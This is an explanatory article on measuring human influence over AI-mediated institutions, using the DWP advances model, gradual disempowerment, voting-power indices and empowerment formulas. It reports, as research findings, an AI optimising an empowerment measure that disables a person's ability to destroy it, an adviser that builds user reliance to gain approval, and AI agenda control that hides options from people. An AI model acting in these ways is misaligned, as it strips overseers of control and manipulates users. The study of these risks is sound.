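# Measuring Human Influence over AI-Mediated Institutions

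## What human influence means and why people want to measure it

An AI-mediated institution is an organisation in which AI recommends, filters, drafts, summarises or makes decisions that affect people. Benefit offices, courts, insurers and social media platforms increasingly fit this description. Human influence over such an institution is how much people's wants or judgements change what it does. There is no agreed unit for measuring this influence, and no single discipline studies it. Political scientists study whether policy follows opinion, psychologists study how officials respond to a machine's advice, and lawyers count appeals. People want to measure it because an institution can keep its staff, elections and complaints procedure while AI decides more and more of the outcomes, and the change could go unnoticed.

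Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, shows the difficulty on a small scale. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. According to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a high-risk request goes to an employee, who reads the available information and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or learn that the model referred the request, and DWP mixes in other requests so that the employee cannot tell from the referral. Requests that no fraud control flags go through automatically. The record withholds the number of requests, but *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother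 Watch based on internal documents, puts it at almost a million a year.

Suppose a model flags a woman's request for money, an official reads the file and approves it, and she is paid the next day. The official influenced the outcome, since he could have refused. So did whoever set the score that triggers a review. Earlier officials also influenced it, because the model learned from the outcomes of past requests. The woman supplied the facts about herself but had no say in which of them counted.

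A person's presence when a decision is made is a poor measure of human influence. An official who approved every file would be present but change nothing. A parliament that writes an eligibility rule shapes a million decisions without being present for any of them. DWP relies on presence when it describes its "ultimate safeguard" as a person always intervening and deciding. This is true for flagged requests, but in the same record DWP also mentions advances "approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if an automatic approval does not count as a decision. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview recorded in August 2025 that he expects governments to promise humans in the loop and competitive pressure to make the promise ineffective. Counting the officials involved would not detect the failure he predicts.

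People also mistake good service for influence. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the median request outside all fraud controls was paid the same day, and the median request that was flagged and approved was paid one day later. A claimant may be content with that and still have no way to get anything different. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction for humanity as a whole. Under its definition, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the course of civilisation and still live in material prosperity. Some researchers define human power in a way that is closer to welfare. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. An advance adds to a claimant's power in that sense, since she can now pay the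 rent, but it gives her no say over DWP.

Feeling heard is also different from having a say. Duvenaud expects politicians who rely on AI advisers to become more effective, so voters will feel better represented, at least in the short run, even as the politicians come to merely pass on the AI's advice. People can also have influence without knowing it, since a person whose complaint changed a rule may never find out. Political efficacy, the belief that one can take part in politics and that government responds, is worth measuring, but measuring this belief is different from measuring influence itself.

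### Three components

Contestability is the practical ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and predict an institution's decisions. Counterfactual impact is how much a decision would have differed if a person's input had been different or absent.

Contestability in the DWP case is lower than the department's transparency record suggests, so a score based on that record alone would be too high. DWP states in the record that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard". But a schedule to the 2013 benefit regulations, headed *Decisions Against Which No Appeal Lies*, covers almost every decision made under the regulations on payments on account, which govern these advances. Turn2us, an advice charity, tells claimants in *How do I challenge a Universal Credit advance decision?* (last reviewed in February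 2026) that they can ask the department to reconsider but have no right of appeal after that. CPAG, a child poverty charity, adds in its *Early Warning System ebulletin June 2022* (2022) that judicial review, a court's check on whether a decision was lawful, is possible in some cases. A refused claimant can also apply again.

Comprehensibility is lower still. DWP withholds the model's architecture and most details of its data under the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so a claimant cannot predict whether the model will flag her. The official cannot explain a referral either, because he does not know where it came from. DWP hides the score from him because he might defer to a high one instead of using his own judgement. The department has given up some comprehensibility so that its staff have more counterfactual impact. That trade is sensible, but it is also a reason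 not to add the components into one number.

Counterfactual impact is the hardest to observe, since nobody sees the same request handled twice. DWP partly addresses this by sending officials a random sample of requests, drawn in equal proportions from those the model rated high and low risk, and comparing the results with those for flagged requests. DWP reports that flagged requests proved fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the sample. ("Equal proportions" presumably means equal sampling rates, since the ratio could not exceed two if half the sample were high risk.) This comparison measures the effect of letting the model choose which files officials read, but not the effect of the officials themselves. Measuring that would require specifying what would happen to a flagged request without an official. The official's impact lies in approvals if the system would otherwise refuse the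 request, and in refusals if it would otherwise pay.

In the department's figures on age, the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet officials refused the flagged older claimants at only 0.58 times the rate of the flagged younger ones. Since the officials did not see the scores, their judgement seems to have undone some of the model's effect, though the older claimants still had their requests held up for review. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce such mismatches, so the officials' decisions may eventually affect later requests too.

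Any of the components can exist without the others. If DWP published the model's inputs and its threshold, claimants could predict a referral, but they still couldn't appeal it or affect the score. If Parliament created a right of appeal, a claimant might win before a tribunal without learning why the model had picked her, and the right would change no decisions in a year when nobody appealed. The official who refuses a request today has a large counterfactual impact on a person who can neither appeal nor understand what happened.

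### Whose influence, and over what

"Human influence" can refer to the influence of officials, of claimants, or of citizens as a body, who act through elections, legislation and public pressure. One group can gain influence at another's expense. A rule that made officials follow a model's output would reduce the influence of reviewers, the employees who can accept or reject an AI recommendation. It might increase the influence of citizens if their representatives had chosen the rule and officials had been ignoring it. An override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change, therefore measures only the reviewers' influence.

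Influence is harder to judge when people act through collective channels. The IMA, a British watchdog for citizens' rights, took up reports that the processing of advance claims might discriminate by nationality. The model does flag non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, but officials refuse the two groups' flagged requests at about the same rate. The IMA's case summary, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), records the outcome as no further action. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the complaint lacked merit or lacked influence. Humanity as a whole doesn't even have such a channel. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), it has "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives, and control at that level is best understood as a collective capacity to set and reset goals.

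Much also depends on what the AI does inside the institution.

| What AI does | What people still do | How their influence can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Set the rules beforehand, challenge results afterwards | Nobody looks at the individual case |
| Recommends | Accept or reject the recommendation | Reviewers follow it whatever the file contains |
| Filters | Choose among the cases or options that get through | Nobody sees what the AI left out |
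| Drafts | Edit and sign | The first version fixes the reasoning, and edits stay small |
| Summarises | Read a digest of what others wrote | Awkward or unusual points drop out before anyone with authority reads them |

Legal writing often uses a simpler division. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel separates automated decision-making with human input from that without it. The DWP model would count as having human input, but that label obscures the model's main effect, which is to filter the requests that reach officials. Officials can refuse a request the model sends them but have no routine way to call in one it passed over. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for power over which options reach the people who choose. An official can lack this power even with complete freedom to decide each file he receives.

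### The gradual disempowerment argument

Much of the current interest in measurement goes back to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who developed the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. They consider today's economies, states and cultures fairly well aligned with human preferences, meaning that on the whole they reward and produce things that people want. This alignment is not guaranteed, and two kinds of control sustain it.

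People exercise explicit control when they act in order to steer institutions, such as by voting or by buying one product rather than another. Implicit control arises because institutions depend on people to operate. A firm needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so the government has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content whether or not anyone votes on it. Employees can also deliberately work slowly when they find an order repugnant. Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

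Suppose that AI does most of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that keep human staff fall behind firms that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less to fear from a population that withholds its labour. People lose implicit control first. Less obviously, their explicit control then weakens too. Buyers steer production only in proportion to what they can spend, and most people's spending money comes from wages. Those in power honour votes only while they have reasons to, and one of those reasons was that the state could not function without its citizens. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, says in an 80,000 Hours interview.

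Kulveit and colleagues add two factors that could speed up the loss of human influence. First, institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more efficiently than human staff did. Second, the economy, the state and culture affect one another. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes the state and culture less likely to protect human work. All of this could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

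The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and power shrinks while their living standards hold up or rise, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the ability to secure what they need. Duvenaud describes how absolute disempowerment could follow relative disempowerment. People could enjoy cheap goods and comfortable flats for a long time while the machine economy grows, then have to compete with it for land or energy. Welfare measures would show a decline only in the second phase, when people might have little influence left with which to respond. A useful measure therefore has to detect relative disempowerment while people still live well.

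Sceptics dispute whether leaders would lose power along with ordinary citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states lose an incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value. But it questions how the people who lead states and the top AI companies could themselves lose power, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their operators do not share. On this view, the danger is that power becomes concentrated in a few people. Duvenaud's counterexample is the English monarchy, which began with absolute power and ended as a figurehead. The example is good evidence that a title can outlive the power behind it, but weaker evidence that this happens quietly, since one king was executed and another deposed along the way. Both sides expect ordinary citizens to lose influence but disagree about leaders, so only a measure that treats the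 two groups separately could show which side is right.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating tasks to AI does not by itself show that people have lost power, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Measuring human influence therefore requires finding out whether these powers would work if someone used them, and counting delegated tasks cannot show that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people have already ceded authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines human control.

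Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators, but they concede that measurement at this scale lacks an external reference point. There is no second civilisation without AI to use as a control group. The standard of measurement may also change. If AI-made culture alters what people want, a survey could find that institutions match preferences perfectly because the preferences had shifted.

### The baseline problem

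Measuring a decline requires a starting level, and "fairly aligned" is a vague one. Someone could accept the whole mechanism of gradual disempowerment and still reject the assumption that institutions were fairly aligned to begin with. Schools, news media and governments may have drifted away from the people they serve long before AI arrived, rewarding whatever was easy to count or profitable, while the public became worse at noticing. In that case, weak institutions and a poorly informed public would be causes of heavy reliance on AI as well as effects of it. Researchers who took their first measurement in 2022 would mistake an already low level for a healthy one, and might blame AI for a decline that began earlier. The usual remedy is to publish the findings so that voters and legislators can react, but their ability to do so would also be in doubt.

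Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that their argument requires much less than a healthy society. They say they do not regard present systems as just, or as fully satisfying human preferences. They claim only that some alignment exists and that AI threatens it. They also observe that even the regimes that seized property and revoked rights still depended on people, which gave people some influence over them and made it hard for a system to neglect basic needs forever. This reply supports the claim that AI could reduce human influence, but it does not establish how much influence people have to lose. The amount may be modest. For most of history ordinary people had almost no control over their governments, as Wiblin notes in introducing the Duvenaud interview, and how much citizens of modern democracies had before AI is a disputed empirical question.

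The benefit case has the same problem on a smaller scale. Refused claimants have no right of appeal, but that rule dates from 2013, and DWP has used the model only since around 2022. According to DWP, before it introduced the model and other data-driven checks, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. Claimants could then try to persuade a person, but the service was slower and they still had no right of appeal. Whether their influence has fallen depends on how much those conversations affected decisions, and inspecting the present system cannot reveal that.

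Even a well-chosen baseline changes over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical study of people who take advice from an AI, compares the assisted person with the same person acting alone. Researchers can in principle observe that unassisted person when the AI is first introduced, but not later, because skills decay with disuse. The study holds the baseline fixed and leaves changes in it to future work. A growing gap between assisted and unassisted officials could mean that the AI has improved or that the officials have forgotten how to do the job. To tell the two apart, researchers need a record of how the officials performed before the AI was introduced and further tests without it afterwards.

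## Formal models of influence

Formal models make it easy to compare an institution with and without AI. A researcher specifies who decides and by what rule, replaces a person with an AI, and calculates how much less the remaining people can change the outcome. Researchers use voting models for groups and empowerment models for one person facing a range of possible outcomes. The calculations are exact, so disagreements about the results are nearly always about the assumptions.

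### Pivotality

A voter is pivotal when changing her vote, and nobody else's, would change the result. The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the probability of being in that position. *Voting in the European Union*, an analysis of how member states share power, gives the formula:

B = η / 2^(N − 1)

N is the number of voters, 2^(N − 1) is the number of ways the others can vote yes or no, and η is the number of those ways that make this voter pivotal. The formula treats every pattern of votes as equally likely. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that this follows from assuming that voters choose independently and that each is as likely to vote yes as no.

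In a five-person committee that approves or rejects grants by majority, a member is pivotal only when the other four split two against two. Those four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are even splits, so if all 16 are equally likely, each member is pivotal with probability 6/16, or 0.375.

If the institution replaces two members with AI systems that always vote alike, the pair acts as a single voter with two votes. A remaining human can change the result only when the other two humans vote one way and the pair votes the other. This happens in 2 of the 8 possible voting patterns, so her pivotality falls to 0.25. The AI pair is pivotal unless the three humans are unanimous, which happens in 2 of their 8 voting patterns, so its pivotality is 0.75.

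Each human's pivotality has fallen by a third, from 0.375 to 0.25, although she has the same vote under the same rule. The loss comes entirely from the two AIs voting alike. If they voted independently, each human's pivotality would still be 0.375, and if two human members had agreed to vote together instead, the other members would have lost just as much. AI systems built on the same underlying model may well vote alike, which would leave a committee with fewer independent voters than seats.

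*Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) describes power indices as measures of how sensitive a decision is expected to be to one member's behaviour. The indices differ in what they assume about the other members. The Shapley-Shubik index, for example, assumes that members join a coalition one by one in random order, and measures how often each member tips it over the threshold. It gives the AI pair half of all the power and each human a sixth, down from a fifth. The two indices agree on the direction of the change here, but a reported figure means little unless the index is named.

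The independence assumption matters more as the group grows. If voters are independent, a voter's chance of being pivotal shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, a result that *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) traces to Penrose. One voter among a million is then pivotal about once in 1,250 votes. But if a shared influence, such as a news story, sets everyone's chance of voting yes, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the voter is pivotal about once in a million votes. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) examines several forms of shared bias and finds that the square-root pattern holds only when voters are independent.

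The same paper distinguishes absolute influence, which is pivotality, from conditional influence, which is how much more likely a yes result is when a given member votes yes than when she votes no. The two are equal when members vote independently but can differ greatly when they don't. Suppose all five committee members read the same AI-written briefing, half the briefings favour yes and half no, and each member follows the briefing 90% of the time. Each member's pivotality is then only 0.05, but her conditional influence is 0.80, and she is on the winning side 90% of the time. An analyst with only voting records might conclude that she was powerful, even though the briefing influences both her vote and the result.

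*Voting in the European Union* stresses that the index measures each player's potential power rather than actual power. This is partly an advantage for studying institutions, because a right to vote is worth something even to a member who currently agrees with everyone, and the index captures that. But the index cannot show whether members think for themselves, because it assumes that they do.

### Decisive coalitions

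Pivotality describes individual members, whereas Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, study groups. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would no longer be decisive if any member left. In the committee of five humans, any three members form a minimal coalition.

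Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can settle decisions. Minimal coalition size is the smallest number of members needed to settle a decision. The composition of minimal coalitions is their mix of humans and AIs. Moon and Boudreaux argue that the metrics apply across many domains and allow comparisons between them, because most collective decisions have some coalition structure.

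In this model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans hold decision-making roles. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who makes up the decisive groups. The third is AI agenda control, in which AI shapes which alternatives reach the human decision-makers. The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

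The grants committee can illustrate all of this except agenda control. In the table, AIs that vote alike count as one voter.

| Committee, deciding by majority | Pivotality of each human | Pivotality of the AIs | Minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 0.375 | none present | Ten, each of three humans |
| Three humans, two seats abolished | 0.5 | none present | Three, each of two humans |
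| Three humans, two AIs voting independently | 0.375 | 0.375 each | Ten, each of three members, one of them all human |
| Three humans, two AIs voting alike | 0.25 | 0.75 together | One of three humans, three of one human with the AI pair |
| Two humans, three AIs voting alike | 0 | 1 together | One, the AIs |

Five humans can form 16 decisive coalitions, and each person belongs to 11 of them (69%). When an AI pair that votes as a bloc replaces two of the humans, there are 8 decisive coalitions. Each remaining human belongs to 5 of them (63%) and the pair belongs to 7 (88%). Under majority rule, a voter's pivotality equals twice this share minus one, so the shares add no information beyond pivotality. The size and composition of the coalitions do add information. The smallest group that can settle a decision shrinks from three independent voters to two, and only one of the four minimal coalitions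 is all human.

An auditor who only counts seats could easily miss this. By that count, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three members each, and humans still fill 60% of the places in them. But six of these coalitions contain two humans and only one of the two AIs, so they cannot form when the AIs always agree.

Abolishing two seats raises the pivotality of the remaining members from 0.375 to 0.5. An average over only these members would show a gain in human influence, although two people have lost theirs completely. Replacing a third human with an AI has a larger effect than replacing the first two, because the AIs then hold a majority and the remaining humans' pivotality falls from 0.25 to zero. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect this kind of nonlinear acceleration, and the metrics do detect it in this example.

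They also recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains. The committee with two AIs suggests that such a requirement could be too weak. Every decisive coalition there includes at least one human, so the committee would satisfy a rule requiring one. Yet the AI pair gets its way whenever at least one of the three humans agrees with it, which happens seven times in eight if the humans vote at random. The committee would also satisfy a requirement that humans be able to win without AI support, since the three humans can outvote the pair if they all agree. A threshold on pivotality would come closer to what people care about, though applying it would require an estimate of how the AIs vote.

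A committee of five humans that requires unanimity would meet the formal condition for the end state, even though each member has a veto. Its only minimal coalition is all five members, and that coalition is decisive for every choice the committee faces. The condition is alarming only when the composition metric shows that the coalition consists of AIs or of very few people.

The mathematics also does not make the end state permanent, unless the choices in question include who gets to decide in future. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the work, Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it would be hard to reverse. The AIs would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many interlinked structures would be costly. These reasons are plausible, but they are not part of the coalition model, so the metrics would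 have to be paired with separate evidence on skills and costs. Moon and Boudreaux recommend collecting some of this evidence by testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. RAND is also developing "agency audits" for new AI models.

Finally, the model does not specify on whose behalf the AIs vote. If the public had chosen what the AI pair should pursue and could change it, some of the pair's 0.75 would belong to the public. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to analyse this in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes in people's preferences and returns a decision, and examine how its decisions change when preferences change. They also list earlier decisions that people could influence, including whether to build the system, what data to use, how to label it and what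 objective to set. They argue that a small number of decision-makers currently make most of these choices. If so, the committee's AI pair mainly extends the influence of its developer and buyer.

### Agenda control

Suppose an AI screens ten possible uses of a budget and the original committee of five humans votes on two of them. Each member is still pivotal with probability 0.375, and every minimal coalition consists of three humans. But the committee cannot choose any of the other eight uses, however its members vote.

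The AI can also influence which of the ten options wins. Suppose all five members rank the options in the same order. If the AI favours their ninth choice, it can pair it with their tenth, and the committee will adopt the ninth. The minutes would record a free and unanimous vote by humans. By choosing the pairs, the AI can obtain any option except the one that everybody ranks last.

Disagreement among the members can give an agenda setter even more influence. Suppose three members are choosing between A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Someone who controls the order of votes can get any result. To get A, they put B against C, and then put the winner, B, against A.

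Majority rule can produce such circles. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any procedure that produces a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings must either have a dictator or violate one of two modest conditions. The first is that the group prefers whatever everyone prefers, and the second is that its choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. A dictator here is a coalition of one that is decisive for every choice, so a strict version of RAND's end state was already possible in committees without AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that most theorists have moved beyond negative readings of the theorem and study the trade-offs between decision procedures. One disadvantage of majority voting is that whoever sets the agenda can influence the outcome.

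Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, since people would not know about the options an AI left out. As warning signs, he suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how broad an AI's authority is. Override rates would not reveal agenda control, because a committee could reject the AI's recommended option at every meeting and still choose only from the AI's list.

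A shortlist does not in itself reduce members' influence. Somebody has to cut a hundred proposals to a few, and before AI a clerk or a chairman usually did it. If every member knows which options were discarded and can restore any of them by asking, the members can still reach all ten outcomes. They lose the most influence when they cannot see the full list, as was true of the officials in the Universal Credit case.

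### Counting what a person can bring about

Voting indices are poorly suited to agenda control because they start from the ballot. Empowerment measures start from the person and ask how many different results she could produce. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the best-known version in 2005. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* writes it, for a single choice, as

E = max I(a; s′)

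Here a is the person's action and s′ is the state of the world that results. I(a; s′) is the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions. If she has k actions, each leading reliably to a different result, her empowerment is log₂ k bits. It is zero if every action leads to the same result, or if the results are random whatever she does.

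An official who alone chooses among ten options therefore has log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of control. If an AI cuts the list to two, she has 1 bit. The measure reflects agenda control, which pivotality did not. It also applies to the committee. Under the Penrose-Banzhaf assumptions, a member of the five-human committee has about 0.10 bits of control over a yes-or-no decision, and about 0.05 after the AI pair joins.

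*A Fair Objective* objects that this version has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Its own measure begins with a set of possible goals, each of which is a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as achieved. For a person h in state s, the capability C to attain a goal g is 1 if s already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is

C(g, s) = γ × (expected value of C(g, s′))

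where s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts delay. If the process ends without reaching the goal, C is zero. In effect C is the probability of attaining the goal, marked down for the time it takes. The person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

with the sum running over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and the paper suggests 2. It rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, four goals that she would each attain half the time add as much to the sum as one goal she is sure to attain. If she can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain, her power is log₂ k bits, so ten sure options again come to 3.3 bits and two to 1 bit.

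The measures give different results when people make mistakes. *A Fair Objective* calculates C from a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal, including her errors and her expectations of others, so long menus can reduce her power. The paper assumes that she picks the right option most often but errs more as wrong options multiply. The best menu length is then roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably she picks what serves her goal. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six options. Applying the same formula gives her 1.02 bits of power with ten options, 1.09 with six and 0.63 with two. An AI that cuts ten options to six therefore slightly increases her power, and cutting ten to two reduces it by only 0.4 bits, compared with the 2.3 that the information-theoretic measure would imply. This supports the commonsense defence of shortlists, within limits.

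To describe a whole population, the paper combines individual scores as

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(s))

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. With ξ = 2, taking away one person's last bit, so that she goes from two sure options to one, outweighs any gain whatever for three others who also started with one bit. A plain average would allow a large gain for the officials to cover a loss for claimants. Which of these is right is a moral question, and someone who cares mainly about total capability could reasonably reject such a strong aversion to inequality. Anyone comparing published scores would at least need to know the value of ξ.

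### The remote control

A short post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, raises an objection to measures of this kind. If an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe without telling her what the buttons do, she is not particularly empowered. Suppose the remote has 1,024 buttons, each with a different and reliable effect. The information-theoretic formula gives her 10 bits, the same as if every button were labeled, because it depends only on how actions lead to results, not on what she knows.

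The goal-based measure does much better. Someone pressing buttons at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting what she wants, whatever it is. With ζ = 2, her power is about 0.001 bits, counting the goal of leaving things as they are, which she already attains. Labelling the buttons raises it to about 10 bits. The difference comes entirely from the model of her behaviour, though, so an analyst who assumed that she understood the remote would calculate 10 bits for the unlabelled one as well.

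The calculation of impact depends partly on comprehensibility, or how well people can predict what their choices will do. A benefit claimant can fill in a form in many ways, and different answers may lead to different results, but most of that control is useless to her if she cannot tell which answers matter. Researchers cannot derive comprehensibility from the formula, so they would need to test it to score an actual institution.

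The post also warns that formal notions of empowerment are not necessarily suitable targets for an AI to optimise. *A Fair Objective* attempts to build such a target, and one of its findings supports the warning. In a simple model where a person can pause or destroy an AI assistant, an AI that optimises the measure will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the assistant would permanently remove the help that makes up part of the person's measured power. Yet being able to get rid of a system is one of the main things people mean by having control over it. A person could therefore score highly on the measure after losing a power that most people would want to keep.

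### Influence lost through advice

A person can have every option open, know what each one does, and still let an adviser choose. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models this case. Its central quantity is ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, with probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway, and with probability ε she does what the advice directs. Reliance then changes according to

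ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. (This η has nothing to do with the one in the voting formula.) If every message builds reliance at 1% and none of it fades, the person follows the advice 63% of the time after a hundred rounds. If reliance also fades at 1%, it levels off at half.

The paper defines a person's power as what she can guarantee:

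W = max min V

V is the value of the outcome by her own standards. The minimum is over everything the adviser might say, and the maximum is over her own plans, which cannot depend on the advice. In the paper's example, she repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy task worth 0. Alone, she would always pick the hard task. With an adviser, she can guarantee only 1 − ε per round, because the adviser could steer the remaining ε.

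Information-theoretic empowerment could miss this loss if it is calculated only from the actions open to her, because she remains free to ignore the advice. The goal-based measure could detect the loss if its model of her behaviour includes deference. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned lean on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. That would correspond to an ε of about 0.72.

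Under the guarantee definition, someone who follows excellent advice is disempowered, because the measure is based on the worst the adviser could do, not on what it actually does. The paper links this to the republican idea of freedom, under which a person with a kind master is still unfree. A critic could reply that people routinely rely on doctors and pilots and are better off for it. The paper partly accommodates this objection by subtracting a credit for an adviser that helps from its overall index of loss. That credit could hide a fall in the guarantee, so the credit and the guarantee are best reported separately.

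The model also shows how an adviser might come to build reliance without aiming to take control. Suppose that its reward is the user's approval, and that users who rely on it more approve of it more. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units now, because it is slightly less useful, and adds 0.01 to a new user's ε. Each unit of ε adds one unit of approval per round, with each later round discounted by a further 5%. If the adviser sends such a message in the first round of a fifteen-round session, the remaining fourteen rounds add 0.097 units of approval, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a sixteen-round session, the remaining rounds add 0.102. The adviser's best policy is therefore to build reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds, but never in sessions of fifteen.

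The figure of sixteen depends entirely on the chosen numbers and is not a fact about chatbots. More generally, measuring ε on the day of deployment cannot rule out a large loss later, because the conversation itself changes ε, so repeated measurement would be needed. The model also omits an important way of using advice, which is to take the information in it and form one's own plan. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model represents only whether people comply, so a researcher who applied it to officials would first have to separate those who were persuaded by new facts from those who complied without being persuaded.

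### Records the models need

All the voting calculations assume a known decision rule, and changing the rule can reverse the result. If the five-person committee required unanimity, each member would be pivotal with probability 1/16. Replacing two members with AIs that vote alike would raise this to 1/8 for each remaining person, because there would be fewer independent vetoes. An auditor who wrongly assumed majority rule would report that their influence had fallen when it had risen. Written rules are only a partial guide, since a committee that formally votes may in practice defer to its chairman. In the Universal Credit case, DWP does not publish the threshold in the rule that sends a request to an official.

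The full set of options is harder to recover. Minutes usually record what a committee chose and perhaps what it rejected, but seldom the options that never reached it. When an AI sorts existing items, the institution can keep the discarded ones and have someone read a random sample, much as DWP sends officials a random sample of advance requests. When an AI condenses public comments, the originals can serve the same purpose if somebody keeps them. When an AI drafts the options itself, no earlier list exists, so researchers would have to ask other people to draw up options independently and see what the AI had left out.

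Researchers need individual votes on many decisions to estimate how correlated the voters are, but many institutions record only the result. Agreement on easy cases is weak evidence of a bloc, because independent voters would also tend to agree on them. Two independent voters who each chose at random would agree ten times in a row only about once in a thousand trials, but the same run would be unsurprising if all ten cases were easy. Close cases are more informative, and so are tests in which the AI systems receive the same file with one detail changed.

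Agreement between a human and an AI is also hard to interpret, because it does not show who followed whom. Their voting records could be identical whether the AI has learned to copy the official, which extends her influence, or she copies the AI, which gives her influence up. An institution could find out which is happening by having officials write down a provisional decision on some files before they see the AI's view.

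## Country democracy indices and studies of whether policy follows opinion

The voting models require a known decision rule, a full list of options and a record of who voted for what, which nobody has for a whole country. Political scientists instead ask experts to rate a country's institutions, or compare its government's actions with opinion polls. The ratings cover more countries and go back further, but the opinion studies come closer to measuring counterfactual impact.

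### Dahl's criteria

The political scientist Robert Dahl described what such ratings would ideally capture. His *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) gives five criteria for a democratic process:

- Effective participation: members have adequate opportunities to express their views and their reasons.
- Voting equality: their votes count equally at the decisive stage.
- Enlightened understanding: they have adequate and equal chances to find out which choice would best serve their interests.
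- Control of the agenda: they alone decide which matters come up for decision.
- Inclusion: almost every adult subject to the decisions is a member.

Enlightened understanding is close to comprehensibility, but Dahl meant understanding of the choice before the voters, not of how an institution reaches its decisions. A voter can know which benefit policy she wants without knowing how DWP's model selects requests for review. Control of the agenda corresponds to counterfactual impact, because it concerns whether the options would have been different if people had wanted different ones. Dahl's criteria include only a collective counterpart to contestability. In *On Democracy* (1998), he wrote that control of the agenda keeps policies always open to change by the members. That lets a majority repeal a benefit rule, but it gives an individual claimant no way to challenge a wrong decision in her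 own case.

Dahl did not think any large country fully met these criteria. He used the word "polyarchy" for the institutions that come closest, including elected officials, free and fair elections, wide suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. The best-known democracy indices mainly measure these institutions. That is reasonable as long as free elections and a free press give citizens understanding and control of the agenda. AI could weaken that connection even if the institutions remain in place.

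### How V-Dem turns answers into scores

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) says that the project measures over 600 attributes and that over 4,200 scholars and other experts have taken part. Some attributes are facts, such as how many chambers a legislature has, but most of those that bear on influence require judgement.

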